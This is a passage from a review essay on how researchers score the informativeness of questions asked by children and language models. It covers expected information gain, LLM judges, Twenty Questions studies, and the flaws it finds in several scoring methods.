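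The method still has a weakness that newer models won't remove by themselves. Toles and colleagues included a dummy program that just repeated the trivia question. It recovered 30%, compared with 12% for Llama 3 8B, a small language model that generated its own questions. They suspect that the answering model tended to choose facts that shared many words with the question. If so, word overlap was again affecting the scores, and a question could score well without asking for the missing fact.

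The proposal also solves only half of the problem that Toles and colleagues raise. They want questions that are easy to answer, but their test doesn't penalize hard ones. The answering model picks from a list of facts, so it never has to recall an answer, look one up or report that it has none. A test could penalize difficulty, but somebody would first have to decide how difficult each question is.

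### Rating scales

Judges can rate such qualities directly if the scale includes them. In *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, Javaji and Zhu (2024) told eight language models to imagine seeing a scientific statement for the first time and to write five questions about it. Three of the eight then rated every set of five, including their own, for relevance, coherence and diversity. To check the ratings, a PhD student rated a sample of 1,320 without knowing which model had written the questions. Agreement, measured by a version of kappa that treats near misses as smaller errors, was 0.74 for relevance and 0.70 for the other two.

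The agreement is good, but it is with only one student. Another person might have used the scales differently, and checking this would require comparing ratings from several people. The scales also suit questions asked out of curiosity better than clarifying questions. Coherence and diversity describe a set of questions, but a user who wants to book a table for Friday doesn't want five diverse questions. None of the three scales measures whether anybody could answer the questions.

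Javaji and Zhu also checked that the ratings could detect bad questions. They had GPT-4 spoil two or four of the five questions in each set, and the ratings fell as they had predicted. But a judge can pass this test without being able to rank two competent askers, just as people could rank six very different Battleship questions but not six similar ones. This may matter for their main finding that Phi-2, with only 2.7 billion parameters, did about as well as much larger models. Javaji and Zhu conclude that size isn't everything. Nearly any fluent model may also be able to write relevant and coherent questions, in which case the scales would show little difference between models.

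### Models as judges

Human rating is slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly have a language model rate the questions and check a sample by hand. How well this works depends on what the model is judging. In *AmbiSteer* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about images, the judge only had to decide whether a reply asked for clarification or listed several possible readings. It agreed with each of two human annotators on 89% to 91% of replies (kappa 0.76 to 0.80). That agreement is high enough to use the judge to count how often a model asks for clarification, but the count doesn't measure how good the questions are.

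*Clarify or Answer* (2026) tests the harder judgement. It also concerns questions about images, in cases where the image and the question leave out something that the model needs to know. A GPT model and human annotators evaluated the clarifying questions that three models asked, and they agreed 84% of the time, with a kappa of 0.66. Together, these two figures imply that they would have agreed on about 53% by chance:

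(0.84 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) = 0.66.

The paper calls the judge a reliable proxy for human evaluation. Whether that is fair depends on how often two people would agree about the same questions. The judge is as good as another person if two people would also agree 84% of the time, but clearly worse if they would agree 95% of the time.

An error rate of 16% also makes it harder to compare models. Suppose that people would approve 80% of one model's questions and 70% of another's, and that the judge is wrong about 16% of the good questions and 16% of the bad ones. It will approve 70.4% of the first model's questions and 63.6% of the second's, so a gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.8. The better model still scores higher, and a larger sample will make up for the smaller gap.

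Judging more questions doesn't help if the judge makes different mistakes from people. *Clarify or Answer* compared its GPT judge with people on the models' answers. They agreed about 82% of the time, and the GPT judge was stricter. People used common sense to fill in what the image didn't show, while the judge required direct visual proof. If it is equally literal about questions, it could mark down a short, natural question that any user would understand and give a higher score to a long one that spells everything out. A model that asks long questions would then win the comparison, however many questions the judge scored.

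## Does the type of a question show how informative it is?

A question's type often indicates its expected information gain (EIG). A question about a feature that several hypotheses share usually has a higher EIG than a question about a single hypothesis, because it splits the possibilities more evenly. This pattern fails when some hypotheses are much more likely than others, or when a broad question applies to almost all or almost none of the remaining hypotheses. Researchers therefore need the probabilities as well as the type to score a question.

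### When naming one hypothesis is the better question

If the answerer makes no mistakes, the EIG of a yes-or-no question depends only on how close the probability of a "yes" is to 50%, so the type matters only because it affects this probability.

If ten hypotheses are equally likely, a question that names one of them has an EIG of 0.47 bits, a question about two has 0.72 bits, and a question about five has 1 bit. With four or more equally likely hypotheses, any question that splits them into two groups of at least two has a higher EIG than a question that names one. With two or three, the types are equally good, because any question that divides the hypotheses singles one out.

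If one hypothesis has a probability of at least 50%, the best yes-or-no question is whether that hypothesis is true, because this question splits the probability as evenly as possible. Any yes-or-no question puts the likely hypothesis on one side, so the hypotheses on the other side can add up to at most 50%. Their total is highest, and the split most even, when that side includes all the other hypotheses.

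Between these two cases, the better type depends on which groups the asker can describe. Ruggeri and Lombrozo gave some of their participants ten reasons why a man might be late for work, with the number of times each reason applied out of 40. The man had forgotten something at home (10 times) or in his car (10). He had to drop off his children (4) or his wife (4), the main street was closed (4), or the police stopped his car (4). The last four reasons were two robberies and two incidents with dogs, at once each. Some possible first questions are:

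| Question | Type | Chance of "yes" | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did he forget something? | Constraint-seeking | 50% | 1.00 |
| Did he forget something at home? | Hypothesis-scanning | 25% | 0.81 |
| Did he have to drop someone off? | Constraint-seeking | 20% | 0.72 |
| Did he have to drop off his children? | Hypothesis-scanning | 10% | 0.47 |
| Did it have something to do with a dog? | Constraint-seeking | 5% | 0.29 |
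| Did a dog bite him? | Hypothesis-scanning | 2.5% | 0.17 |

The best question on this list is constraint-seeking, but so is the second worst.

### Equal and unequal reasons

In their first study, Ruggeri and Lombrozo tested whether people take this into account. Their 174 participants, from two schools in Livorno, each played one game. About half had ten equally likely reasons, and the others had unequal ones. Constraint-seeking questions made up 41% of the total when the reasons were equally likely and 26% when they were not:

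| Average age | Constraint-seeking, equal reasons | Constraint-seeking, unequal reasons | Pseudo-constraint, equal reasons | Pseudo-constraint, unequal reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 32% | 15% | 4% | 3% |
| 10 | 27% | 12% | 8% | 17% |
| 17 | 59% | 44% | 22% | 26% |
| All | 41% | 26% | 12% | 16% |

The share fell by 15 to 17 percentage points in every age group. The evidence for the youngest group is weak on its own (p = 0.079), but nothing suggests that the groups reacted differently.

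One figure in the paper makes the two types look further apart than they were. Ruggeri and Lombrozo put the EIG of testing one of ten equally likely reasons at 0.15 bits, but the formula gives 0.47. Their figure is log₂ 10 − log₂ 9, which is the gain if the answer is "no". One time in ten the answer is "yes", which gains 3.32 bits:

EIG = (1/10 × 3.32) + (9/10 × 0.15) = 0.47 bits.

Testing one reason therefore gives about two thirds as much information as asking about two reasons, rather than a fifth. The prediction holds after the correction, because with unequal reasons the information from the best hypothesis-scanning question still rises from 0.47 to 0.81 bits.

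However, asking fewer constraint-seeking questions was not the ideal response. As Ruggeri and Lombrozo acknowledge, the best opening question was constraint-seeking in both conditions, because "Did he forget something?" was worth a full bit. Naming a likely reason makes more sense for someone who hasn't thought of that question, or who wants a one-in-four chance of winning immediately.

The labels also hide how well people chose which reason to test. When participants with unequal reasons opened with a hypothesis-scanning question, 88% of the young adults tested one of the two most likely reasons, compared with 46% of the youngest children and 44% of the ten-year-olds. A quarter of the youngest children tested one of the least likely. Using the gains in the table of questions, these openings were worth about 0.77 bits for the young adults, 0.60 for the ten-year-olds and 0.55 for the youngest,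 although they all have the same label. (Ruggeri and Lombrozo suggest that children drew on their own lives, since 84% of them first tested whether the man had to drop off his children. That can't be true of all the children, because nearly half of them started with a more likely reason.)

Some questions mention a feature but fit only one remaining reason. These pseudo-constraint questions made up 5% of the youngest children's questions about single reasons, 20% of the ten-year-olds' and 51% of the young adults'. Ruggeri and Lombrozo think older participants knew what a good question usually looks like and sometimes used that form even when it was no more informative than naming a single reason.

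The share of constraint-seeking questions was more than twice as high among the young adults as among the children, but the young adults did not finish reliably sooner. The number of questions depended more on whether the true reason was likely. When some reasons were more likely than others, participants needed 4.2 questions if the true reason was likely and 5.9 if it was unlikely.

The size of the game partly explains this. With ten equally likely reasons, naming them one by one takes 5.5 questions on average, and halving the set each time takes about four. So even a perfect strategy saves only one or two questions, and a mediocre constraint-seeking question saves less.

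### When nobody lists the reasons

In Ruggeri and Lombrozo's second study, 273 participants had to find out why a man, a boy or an alien was late. The answer had three steps. In the likely version, a driver had run a red light and caused an accident, which led to a traffic jam. In the unlikely version, a pipe had burst and flooded the house, so somebody had to wait for the plumber.

Constraint-seeking questions made up 5% of the youngest children's questions, 16% of the ten-year-olds' and 30% of the young adults'. These shares cover only participants who found the whole answer, and 70 of the 96 youngest children gave up before finding it.

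People changed the type of their questions as they went along. After a "no" to a constraint-seeking question, 57% of the next questions were also constraint-seeking, compared with 23% after a "yes". After a hypothesis-scanning question, the shares were 20% after a "no" and 6% after a "yes". Ruggeri and Lombrozo attribute this to a "no" removing the obvious candidates and leaving a more even spread, which favours a broad question. A "yes" to a broad question may also leave so few candidates that naming one becomes sensible. Either way, it would be a mistake to count the switch to hypothesis-scanning as a decline in quality.

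When the answer was unlikely, participants who asked a larger share of constraint-seeking questions tended to need fewer questions, but the correlation was weak (−0.26). When the answer was likely, there was almost no correlation (−0.03).

Ruggeri and Lombrozo propose that people follow a simple rule of testing a hypothesis directly if it is clearly more likely than the others, and otherwise asking about a group. They don't specify how much more likely it has to be. The calculation above sets an upper limit of 50% probability for someone who wants the highest EIG from the next question, since naming a hypothesis is always best once it is that likely.

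### Why was Toma late?

Choosing between ready-made questions provides a cleaner test, because a child who can't think of a good broad question can still recognise one. Ruggeri and colleagues showed five-year-olds a picture book about Toma, the monster who is often late for school. Each page gave the reason for one day. Toma was then late again, and two friends each asked a question to find out why. One question was constraint-seeking and the other hypothesis-scanning, and the child had to say which friend would find out first. By changing how often each reason had occurred, the experimenters could reverse which question had the higher EIG:

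| Experiment | Toma's past reasons | EIG of constraint-seeking question | EIG of hypothesis-scanning question | Children who chose the higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, equal | Six reasons, once each | 1.00 (3 of 6 days) | 0.65 (1 of 6) | 70% |
| 1A, unequal | One reason five times, three once | 0.81 (2 of 8 days) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 73% |
| 1B | One reason five times, three once | 0.81 (6 of 8 days) | 0.95 (5 of 8) | 70% |
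| 1C | One reason three times, seven once | 0.97 (4 of 10 days) | 0.88 (3 of 10) | 72% |

(Three of the paper's own figures differ by 0.01 or 0.02 because of rounding.)

Most children chose equally well in all four rows when scored by EIG, but scoring by question type would rate their choices as good in the first and last rows and bad in the two middle rows.

Experiments 1B and 1C rule out two simpler explanations for the children's choices. In 1A, the better question was also more likely to get a "yes", so children might have chosen it for that reason. In 1B, the better question was less likely to get a "yes", and children still preferred it. In 1C, the worse question mentioned the most common reason, and most children rejected it, so they weren't just picking whichever question mentioned that reason.

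The children also can't have been choosing the question that most raised their chance of a correct guess, because both questions raise it by the same amount in all four rows. But counting the pictures and picking the question that split them more evenly would have worked every time.

The 70% rate may also include many correct guesses. Each child chose once between two questions, so if those who couldn't tell which was better picked at random, only about 40% of all the children recognised the better question.

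A second experiment, with 100 children aged three to five, added another round. Children who chose the more informative question heard Toma answer "no", saw the remaining reasons and chose again. In half of the conditions, the more informative type of question changed between rounds. In the first round, 58% chose correctly, and 69% of those children chose correctly again. Ruggeri and colleagues conclude that the successful children could adjust to the new situation. That may be so, but a small number of such children would be enough to produce these success rates. If a fifth of the group always chose correctly and the others guessed, 60% would choose correctly in the first round and 67% of those would do so again in the second.

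Even a game without words can produce questions of the expected type that carry little information. In *Efficient Detectives in the Sandbox*, Chai, Stanciu and Ruggeri (2023) had 76 children aged three to seven search for a treasure in one of 16 buckets of sand. Children traded stickers to use cardboard "scanners" that covered one, two, four or eight buckets and made a sound if the treasure was underneath. With no clues, 59.5% started with the largest scanner, which is equivalent to asking a perfect constraint-seeking question.

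In a later round, some children saw flags in 15 buckets and heard that other children had found treasure in those buckets the day before. The experimenters meant this as a clue to the one bucket without a flag. Half of these 38 children started with the one-bucket scanner, which matches the predicted switch to hypothesis-scanning. But only 10 of those 19 aimed it at the bucket without a flag. The other nine also used the nonverbal equivalent of a hypothesis-scanning question, but on a bucket that the clue gave them no special reason to test.

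### From Toma to ChatGPT

GPT-3, a language model from 2020, also chose correctly in two versions of the Toma problem in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022). In the first, Toma was late on six days, including three when he couldn't find something and two when his bicycle broke, and GPT-3 preferred the question about lost things. In the second, his bicycle broke on five days out of eight and he couldn't find something on two, and GPT-3 preferred the question about the bicycle.

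This is weak evidence that GPT-3 could judge how informative a question is. A model that picked at random would get both right a quarter of the time. In both versions, the better question was also more likely to get a "yes", the problem that Experiment 1B was designed to solve five years earlier. Binz and Schulz also warn that GPT-3's training data may have included these famous experiments or similar texts. Binz and Schulz changed some details, such as the most common reason, so GPT-3 can't simply have repeated the published answer. But small changes made it fail on other problems in the same set. On a well-known card puzzle, for instance, it answered wrongly when they listed the same cards in a different order.

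A year later, researchers began to label the questions that models produced themselves. Bertolazzi, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT’s Information Seeking Strategy*, had ChatGPT, then based on GPT-3.5, play Twenty Questions with lists of eight candidates. Each list contained two groups of four, such as fruit and weapons, and each group divided again into pairs, so a good player could always halve what was left. They compared ChatGPT with two ideal types of player:

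| Player | Constraint-seeking questions | Questions per game |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the list, then names candidates | 57% | 3.5 |
| Names candidates one by one | 0% | 4.0 |
| ChatGPT | 74% | 7.2 |

(The figure of 4.0 is an approximation. A player who has to name the target needs 4.5 questions on average.)

ChatGPT asked the largest share of constraint-seeking questions but still took by far the longest. Much as an adult would, it started with broad questions and named candidates towards the end. Its first question was nearly perfect, but its later ones gained less information than naming candidates would have. On the second turn, 39% of its questions had an EIG of zero. Across all turns, 29% of its questions came after only one candidate was left. These two groups overlap if some games were already down to one candidate by the second turn.

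The labels didn't reflect this because a question could count as constraint-seeking without being able to rule out any candidates. Bertolazzi and colleagues labeled a question hypothesis-scanning if it named a candidate or, in 8% of cases, if it mentioned a feature that only one candidate had. They labeled every other question constraint-seeking, even if it asked about a feature that all the remaining candidates shared.

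Part of ChatGPT's trouble was keeping track of the candidates. When instructed to list the remaining ones before each question, it needed 6.4 questions instead of 7.2, and its questions were more informative on every turn. Some of the measured waste may be measurement error, because Bertolazzi and colleagues used ChatGPT to decide which candidates fitted each question, and it was right in 83% of the cases they checked. Those judgements don't affect the number of questions per game.

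### Training a model on informative questions

In *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*, Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi (2024) trained a small model, Llama 2, to ask informative questions. On most of their tests, the trained model asked fewer constraint-seeking questions, though it should have asked more if such questions were better in themselves.

They made the training data by having the model play 10,000 games with eight candidates each:

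1. The model proposed a question.
2. The same model, in another role, answered the question for every candidate, which gave the question's EIG.
3. If the question did not split the candidates in half, the model proposed another, until one did.
4. Mazzaccara and colleagues paired each question worth 1 bit with the rejected ones worth less than 0.8 bits.

This produced 55,000 pairs. A method called direct preference optimisation then adjusted the model to make the better question in each pair more likely and the worse one less likely, without any instruction about which type to prefer.

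The table gives the results before and after training. The number of questions of each type is the average length of a successful game multiplied by that type's share:

| Candidates | Share constraint-seeking | EIG of constraint-seeking questions | Constraint-seeking questions per game | Hypothesis-scanning questions per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 from familiar categories | 53% → 40% | 0.42 → 0.62 | 3.7 → 2.1 | 3.4 → 3.1 |
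| 8 everyday things | 56% → 32% | 0.35 → 0.56 | 4.2 → 1.7 | 3.3 → 3.5 |
| 8 celebrities | 68% → 46% | 0.44 → 0.59 | 5.2 → 2.4 | 2.4 → 2.7 |
| 16 from familiar categories | 61% → 49% | 0.39 → 0.51 | 5.8 → 3.1 | 3.7 → 3.2 |
| 29 mixed concepts | 36% → 38% | 0.48 → 0.41 | 3.1 → 3.1 | 5.6 → 5.0 |

In the first four tests, the share of constraint-seeking questions fell by 12.6 to 23.5 percentage points, so the model did worse when scored by question type. The share fell mostly because the games got shorter. Each constraint-seeking question gained more information, so the model needed only about half as many, while the number of hypothesis-scanning questions hardly changed. On the first list, the model also found the target more often, in 69% of games instead of 57%.

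One of their examples shows where the extra information came from. The candidates were four birds (chicken, robin, starling and partridge) and four mammals (elk, fox, hamster and buffalo). Both versions of the model first asked whether the target was a bird, and the answer was "no". The untrained model then asked whether it was a mammal, though the answer had to be "yes". The trained model asked whether it was a large hoofed animal, which separates the elk and the buffalo from the fox and the hamster. Both follow-up questions are constraint-seeking because they mention a feature that several candidates share, but the untrained model's question gives 0 bits of information and the trained model's gives 1 bit.

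The exception is the list of 29 concepts, which mixed objects like a frisbee with abstractions like global poverty. On that list, the share of constraint-seeking questions rose slightly and their EIG fell. But there were only 29 such games, and the averages cover only the ones the model won, five before training and nine after. The differences could easily be due to chance.

Hartmann, Harvey and colleagues (2026), in *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs*, designed their training to produce a larger share of specific guesses. They rewarded Qwen2.5 models both for EIG and for finding the target in few questions. In early trials the models rarely guessed, although only a correct guess can win the game. Hartmann and colleagues therefore left out the EIG reward at first, which made guesses more frequent, and added it later.

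Qwen2.5 dates from 2024, and no one appears to have published counts of question types for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. *Re-Search*, which tests GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among others, builds on the research with children but scores how much of a paper's idea a model recovers. The shares for ChatGPT and Llama 2 are therefore a poor guide to how current models divide their questions among types, though the reasons those shares were misleading don't depend on the model.

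### What type labels can diagnose

The best share of constraint-seeking questions depends on how many candidates there are and how likely each one is. It was 57% for ChatGPT's lists of eight equally likely candidates, but it would be 86% with 1,024 candidates and zero with two. If one candidate is very likely from the start, the best player names it first.

The labels can point to a particular fault when they are compared with the right standard. ChatGPT's share of constraint-seeking questions was 74%, well above the 57% that was ideal for its lists, which suggests that it kept asking them after they had stopped helping. The trained Llama 2's share was below 57% on all three kinds of lists with eight candidates. It asked about two constraint-seeking questions per game, as the ideal player does, but then named about three candidates when one or two should have been enough. Since its constraint-seeking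 questions gained only about 0.6 bits each, it probably started guessing with too many candidates left. ChatGPT needed to keep track of what it had excluded, and Llama 2 needed to divide the list better before guessing.

When there is a list of candidates, though, a coder can record more than the question's type with almost no extra work. To tell a constraint-seeking question from a pseudo-constraint, the coder must already work out which remaining candidates the question covers. If the candidates are equally likely, the EIG formula needs only the number covered and the number remaining. Recording only the type discards these numbers, so it hides any difference in EIG between asking whether the target is a mammal and asking whether it has hooves.

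Labels are most useful where nobody can list the possible explanations, as in Ruggeri and Lombrozo's second study. Two coders agreed almost perfectly (kappa 0.993) on whether a question in that study tested a specific explanation or a broader one. But without a list, coders can't spot pseudo-constraints, which are questions that seem broad but cover only one explanation that the asker still considers possible. Some of the 30% of young adults' questions that the coders labelled constraint-seeking may have been pseudo-constraints.

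## Whose uncertainty should the score measure?

To calculate a question's expected information gain (EIG), a researcher needs a list of hypotheses and a probability for each one. In most guessing games, the researcher supplies the list and treats every entry as equally likely. An open conversation has no such list, so the researcher has to decide whose beliefs to use.

The score can measure the uncertainty of an ideal observer, which draws every correct conclusion from the answers so far, or of the asking model itself, whose beliefs may be wrong. The researcher can also have a second model read the conversation and estimate what one should believe.

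Suppose the answers so far leave an eagle, a platypus, a dog and a horse, all equally likely, and the asker's next question is "Does it lay eggs?" The ideal observer knows that the eagle and the platypus lay eggs. The asking model assigns 91% probability to the dog and 3% to each of the others. The second model assigns equal probability to all four but wrongly predicts that a platypus doesn't lay eggs.

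| Beliefs used | Chance of "yes" | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 50% | 1.00 |
| Second model | 25% | 0.81 |
| Asking model | 6% | 0.33 |

The choice of beliefs also affects which question ranks highest. "Is it the dog?" is worth 0.44 bits under the asking model's beliefs, more than the question about eggs. Under the ideal observer's beliefs, it is worth 0.81 bits, but the question about eggs is worth more. A score based on the asking model's beliefs would therefore give the higher rating to a guess that results from overconfidence.

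### Open questions without a list

*GuessingGame* (Hutson, Vennemeyer and colleagues, 2025) bases the score on a second model's beliefs. The asker has up to 50 turns to identify an everyday object and can ask almost anything except "What is the object?" In one game, it correctly guessed an abacus after learning that the object was made of wood and beads, that people used it for calculations and that schools often had one. Each setting had 858 games, one for each object, and most used Llama-3.3 70B, a model from 2024.

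Since nobody can list every object, Hutson and colleagues track beliefs about concepts such as "metal" or "kitchen appliance". The belief is empty at the start of a game, and a program updates it after each answer:

1. An interpreter model reads the question and answer and names up to five concepts. It gives each a relevance r between −1 and 1. A score of −0.8 for "plastic" becomes 0.8 for "not plastic".
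2. If a concept is already in the belief, the program multiplies its weight by eʳ. A new concept gets the weight eʳ.
3. The program rescales the weights to add up to 1 and drops concepts below a cutoff.

The score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the belief has moved:

gain = Σ b(c) after × log₂ [b(c) after / b(c) before],

where b(c) is the weight of concept c. This is a realised gain, not an expected one.

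Divergence measures how far a belief moves, which can differ from the drop in entropy. When the assistant that is 93% sure of a dinner for two gets the answer "no", its entropy rises by 2.25 bits, but its belief moves by 3.84 bits. A "yes" moves it by only 0.10 bits. The average, weighted by how likely each answer is, is 0.37 bits, which equals the question's EIG. Divergence is therefore a sound way to score an answer if the beliefs before and after it are sound.

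### Filtering a knowledge graph

Hutson and colleagues also score questions with ConceptNet, a large database of everyday facts such as "a knife is sharp". A program turns the answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for ConceptNet concepts with a similar meaning. It then keeps every remaining object that ConceptNet links to at least one of those concepts. If this cuts 8,000 objects to 1,000, the gain is log₂(8,000/1,000), or 3 bits.

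This score uses a list of candidates and needs no interpreter model, but the filter is crude. The answer "wood and beads" keeps every object with either material, even though an abacus has both, so a more detailed answer can remove fewer objects. A bare "no" gives no property to filter by. ConceptNet also has gaps, and an answer that wrongly removes the true object still counts as a gain.

### What the two scores predicted

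Games with a higher gain were shorter. One standard deviation more gain went with a 43% shorter game on the belief score and a 19% shorter game on the ConceptNet score. The correlation between average gain and game length was −0.63 for the belief score. (The p-value reported for it corresponds to about 110 games, not 858.)

The scores agreed that questions about an object's attributes, such as its size or material, gained the most. They disagreed about direct guesses and locations. The table gives the average gain in standard deviations from the mean:

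| Question | Share of questions | Belief score | ConceptNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 37.6% | +0.19 | +0.24 |
| Function | 23.6% | −0.07 | −0.18 |
| Direct guess | 21.7% | +0.08 | −0.13 |
| Category | 14.0% | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Location | 2.9% | −0.19 | +0.08 |
| Any open question | 5.9% | +0.12 | +0.03 |
| Any yes-or-no question | 94.1% | −0.12 | −0.03 |

(The mean can't be the average over all questions. If 94.1% of them were 0.12 below it, the rest would have to be 1.9 above it.)

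Hutson and colleagues tested which score ranked the question types correctly by limiting the asker to one type of question plus direct guesses. The asker found the object in 35.8% of games with attribute questions, 31.0% with function questions and 18.4% with location questions. The belief score ranks the three types in the same order, while the ConceptNet score puts location above function. This favours the belief score, but a random ranking of three types would match the results one time in six.

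Two changes to the instructions had much larger effects. Llama often kept asking near-identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. Forbidding two questions of the same type in a row raised its success rate from 39.4% to 80.0%. Requiring open questions, except for direct guesses, raised it to 97.4%. Part of that improvement is due to the answerer, which has to supply a fact when asked "What is it used for?" but only a yes or no when asked "Is it used for cooking?"

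Hutson and colleagues also applied the belief score to 160 games played by people. Two of the four players were authors of the paper, and the other two were volunteers who didn't know the task:

| Player | Success | Questions per won game | Correlation of average gain with game length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, standard | 39.4% | 23 | −0.63 |
| Llama, no type twice in a row | 80.0% | 13 | −0.69 |
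| Llama, open questions | 97.4% | 8 | −0.51 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 64.1% | 20 | −0.33 |
| Authors | 96.3% | 7 | −0.95 |
| Volunteers | 88.8% | 9 | −0.90 |

They take the human results as preliminary evidence that the score measures how informative questions are in general, whoever asks them.

### How new concepts inflate the belief score

The printed formula has a flaw that makes these correlations hard to interpret. It would divide by zero for a new concept, which had no weight before the answer. Hutson and colleagues avoid this by using a minimum of 10⁻¹² for the old belief, so a concept that the interpreter names for the first time seems to rise from one in a trillion.

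In their example, an answer about a shiny, metallic object leads the interpreter to name metal (0.9), steel (0.7) and aluminium (0.6). If this is the first answer of the game, the weights become 39%, 32% and 29%. The next answer could then have these gains, before any concepts are dropped:

| What the interpreter names next | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|
| The same three concepts with the same relevance | 0.01 |
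| One new concept with a relevance of 0.01 | 19.0 |
| One new concept with a relevance of 0.9 | 27.5 |

Identifying one of 858 equally likely objects takes 9.7 bits, yet a single new, almost irrelevant concept adds about twice that to the score. The size of the gain depends mostly on the arbitrary minimum. With a minimum of 0.01 instead of 10⁻¹², the 27.5-bit gain would shrink to 3.9 bits.

Dropping concepts can make the problem worse. Hutson and colleagues chose a cutoff of 35%, which would remove steel and aluminium after the first answer. If the interpreter named the same three concepts again, steel and aluminium would count as new, and an answer that added nothing would gain more than 20 bits.

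The flaw may explain why direct guesses get above-average belief scores. A "no" to "Is it a table?" rules out almost nothing, but the interpreter can record "not a table" as a new concept.

The score also has a built-in correlation with the length of the game. Every concept is new after the first answer, so the first question always gains between 37.5 and 39.9 bits. Even if all later questions gained nothing, the average would be about 5.5 bits in a game of 7 questions and 1.5 bits in a game of 25. Shorter games would have higher averages however good the questions were, and the correlation between average and length would be close to −1. The strong correlations in the human games are therefore weak evidence that the score measures the quality of questions.

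The way Hutson and colleagues chose their settings adds to the doubt. They tested cutoffs on 40 games and chose theirs because it gave one of the strongest links between high gain and short games. The correlation was −0.78 with a cutoff of 35%, −0.10 with 45% and +0.45 with 65%, meaning that at 65% higher gain went with longer games. For the ConceptNet score, they tried seven thresholds for how similar an answer and a concept must be. They used the only one that gave a statistically significant effect on game length in the model behind the 19% figure.

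Some of the results suggest that the belief score still measures something real. Average gain fell sharply when the asker repeated the same type of question, which wouldn't happen if the interpreter found the same number of new concepts every time. The released code may also treat new concepts differently than the printed formula does. A better test would leave out the first question, give new concepts a realistic starting weight, and check whether a question's score predicts how many more questions the asker needs.

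### Taking hypotheses from the asking model

Researchers can also prompt the model that asks the questions to state what it considers possible. In *Uncertainty of Thoughts* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a model proposes several questions and, for each one, sorts the remaining possibilities by the answer each would lead to. The method treats all possibilities as equally likely, favours questions that split them evenly, and looks up to three steps ahead.

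Hu and colleagues tested this both with a list they supplied and with one the model made itself. On a medical test with five diseases, GPT-4 using the method found the right one in 97% of cases with the supplied list and 49% with its own. But the supplied list also raised GPT-4's success from 44% to 91% when it asked questions without the method, so much of the benefit came from knowing which diseases were possible. In a guessing game with 111 common items, the supplied list raised GPT-4's success from 55% to 71% with the method but only from 49% to 51% without it, so the quality of the list seems to have affected the choice of questions.

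Sorting possibilities into "yes" and "no" groups also assumes that each answer rules some of them out completely. But as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, a patient without a fever may still have COVID-19.

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, allow for uncertain answers. Their method has the asking model name a varied set of hypotheses, checks each against all the answers so far, and removes those that don't fit. The remaining hypotheses get equal probabilities. The model then estimates how likely each answer to a proposed question would be if a given hypothesis were true, which leads to

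EIG = entropy of the answer − average entropy of the answer once the hypothesis is known.

The formula for unreliable answers in Battleship has the same form, but there the second term is the same for every question. Here it depends on the question. Choudhury and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which the target is a man born in the 20th century, and the hypotheses include Barack Obama, Banksy and Elvis Presley:

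| Question | Entropy of the answer | Average entropy once the person is known | EIG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was he born in Antarctica? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Is he an artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| Is he European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Does he prefer thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

The answer to the question about metal is almost as uncertain as the answer about Europe. But knowing who the man is would hardly help anyone predict his taste in metal, so learning his taste would do little to identify him.

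In games about celebrities, GPT-4o found the target 86% of the time with the full formula and 64% with only the first term. When a different model gave the answers, the method also did better than directly prompting the model for a question. This matters because a user won't answer exactly as the asking model predicts.

### When the asking model's beliefs are wrong

A model is well calibrated if the things it considers 90% likely turn out to be true about 90% of the time. Choudhury and colleagues found that models' beliefs in these games were often poorly calibrated. When they drew 200 hypotheses from a model in the middle of one game, most were repeats of a few famous people, such as Vincent van Gogh. In another game, GPT-4o-mini proposed Angela Davis and Rosa Parks after learning that the target was male.

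Using a model's raw beliefs directly can be worse than not calculating anything. When GPT-4o had to identify animals, it succeeded 93% of the time with the full method, 45% when simply prompted to ask whatever it considered informative, and 25% with its raw beliefs. Across six models and three sets of targets, raw beliefs did worse than simple prompting in 11 of 18 comparisons. Bad questions may not explain the whole drop, because the beliefs probably also determined the final guess.

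Giving the remaining hypotheses equal probabilities prevents overconfidence, but it doesn't make the beliefs calibrated. Equal probabilities make sense in a game where the experimenters are equally likely to pick any target. They would be a bad fit for the dinner booking, because the assistant would have to treat a party of eight as just as likely as a party of two, even if it knew that the user nearly always dines with one friend.

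Entropy can't reveal this kind of error, because it also falls when a model becomes sure of something false. Suppose the target is the horse, and the asker goes from 25% on each of the four animals to 97% on the dog and 1% on each of the others. Its entropy drops from 2 bits to 0.24, which looks like progress, but the probability it assigns to the horse drops from 25% to 1%.

If the researcher knows the target, they can track that probability instead. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (Auzina, Strüber and colleagues, 2026) uses the change in this probability after each step as a training reward. Models trained this way gathered information better than models rewarded only for the outcome. *Measuring Belief Updates in Curious Agents* uses the logarithm of the same probability to test models in Twenty Questions, and reports that Qwen3 models struggle to update their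 beliefs. A model can score low on this measure even after asking a good question, if it fails to learn from the answer.

### Ambiguous to whom?

Whether an assistant should ask at all can also depend on whose beliefs count. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. The paper defines a question's world ambiguity as the number of correct answers it has, and its model ambiguity as the number of those answers that a particular model knows. This question has a world ambiguity of at least two, but a model ambiguity of one for a model that knows only the 2016 cast.

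To estimate model ambiguity, Tang and colleagues ask the model six times to list every plausible answer. For each answer, the model writes a more specific question that should lead to it, such as one that names the 1967 film, and then answers that question ten times. The original answer counts if the model gives it at least six times. With GPT-5.4-mini and 100 carefully checked questions, an average of 82% of the answers that passed were among the correct answers the model knew, and the method found 75% of the correct answers it knew. A false answer can pass if the model gives it consistently.

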